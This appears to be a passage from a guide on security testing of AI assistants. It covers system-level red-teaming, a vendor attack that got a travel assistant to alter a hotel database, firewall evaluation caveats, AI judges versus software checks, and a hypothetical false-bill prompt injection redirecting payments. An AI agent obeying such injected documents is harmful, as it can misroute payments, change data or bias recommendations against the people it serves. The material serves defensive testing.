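Testing the model alone misses what the surrounding software allows it to do. The security company DeepKeep attacked Milliman's travel assistant through its public interface and got it to add a column to the hotel database. A test of the model alone would not have revealed that the assistant had permission to do this. DeepKeep also tested its own firewall on the assistant and found that it blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. Milliman does not report how many attacks this involved or whether DeepKeep revised them to get past the firewall. Customers should have someone else test a security product if the company that tested it also sells it.

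Testing with public attacks makes an assistant look safe if its model or filter has already been trained to resist them. The team should keep those attacks as a quick check for old faults and report their results separately from the results of adaptive attacks.

An AI judge can also be wrong about whether an attack worked, so ordinary software should check the outcome wherever it can. Hofer and colleagues used ordinary software to measure attack success. In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, software checked the agent's actions in 39 of 41 scenarios, and an AI judge mostly assessed what the agent told the user. The purchasing company can use software to check the test copy's outgoing mail and database directly. It will still need an AI judge for biased recommendations, so a person should grade a sample of the judge's verdicts, including cases it marked as safe.

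Fixing only the wording of a successful attack leaves the underlying fault in place, but it is tempting because the repair takes minutes and the saved attack then fails. Suppose the company later lets the assistant prepare payments, and a test finds an attack like the false bill. The team could train its filter to catch the notice about a changed account, but Ma and colleagues point out that AutoDojo would run again and look for text that the retrained filter misses. The fault is that an account number can pass from a stranger's document into a payment. If the payment software takes the number only from the approved supplier record, no wording in the bill can change it.

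After a repair, the team should replay the saved attack and then search for other attacks that produce the same harmful outcome. For the chat assistant, that search should cover contracts and saved memories as well as email. If a supplier can still win the recommendation with a sentence in a contract appendix, the team has to block that attack too before switching the feature on.
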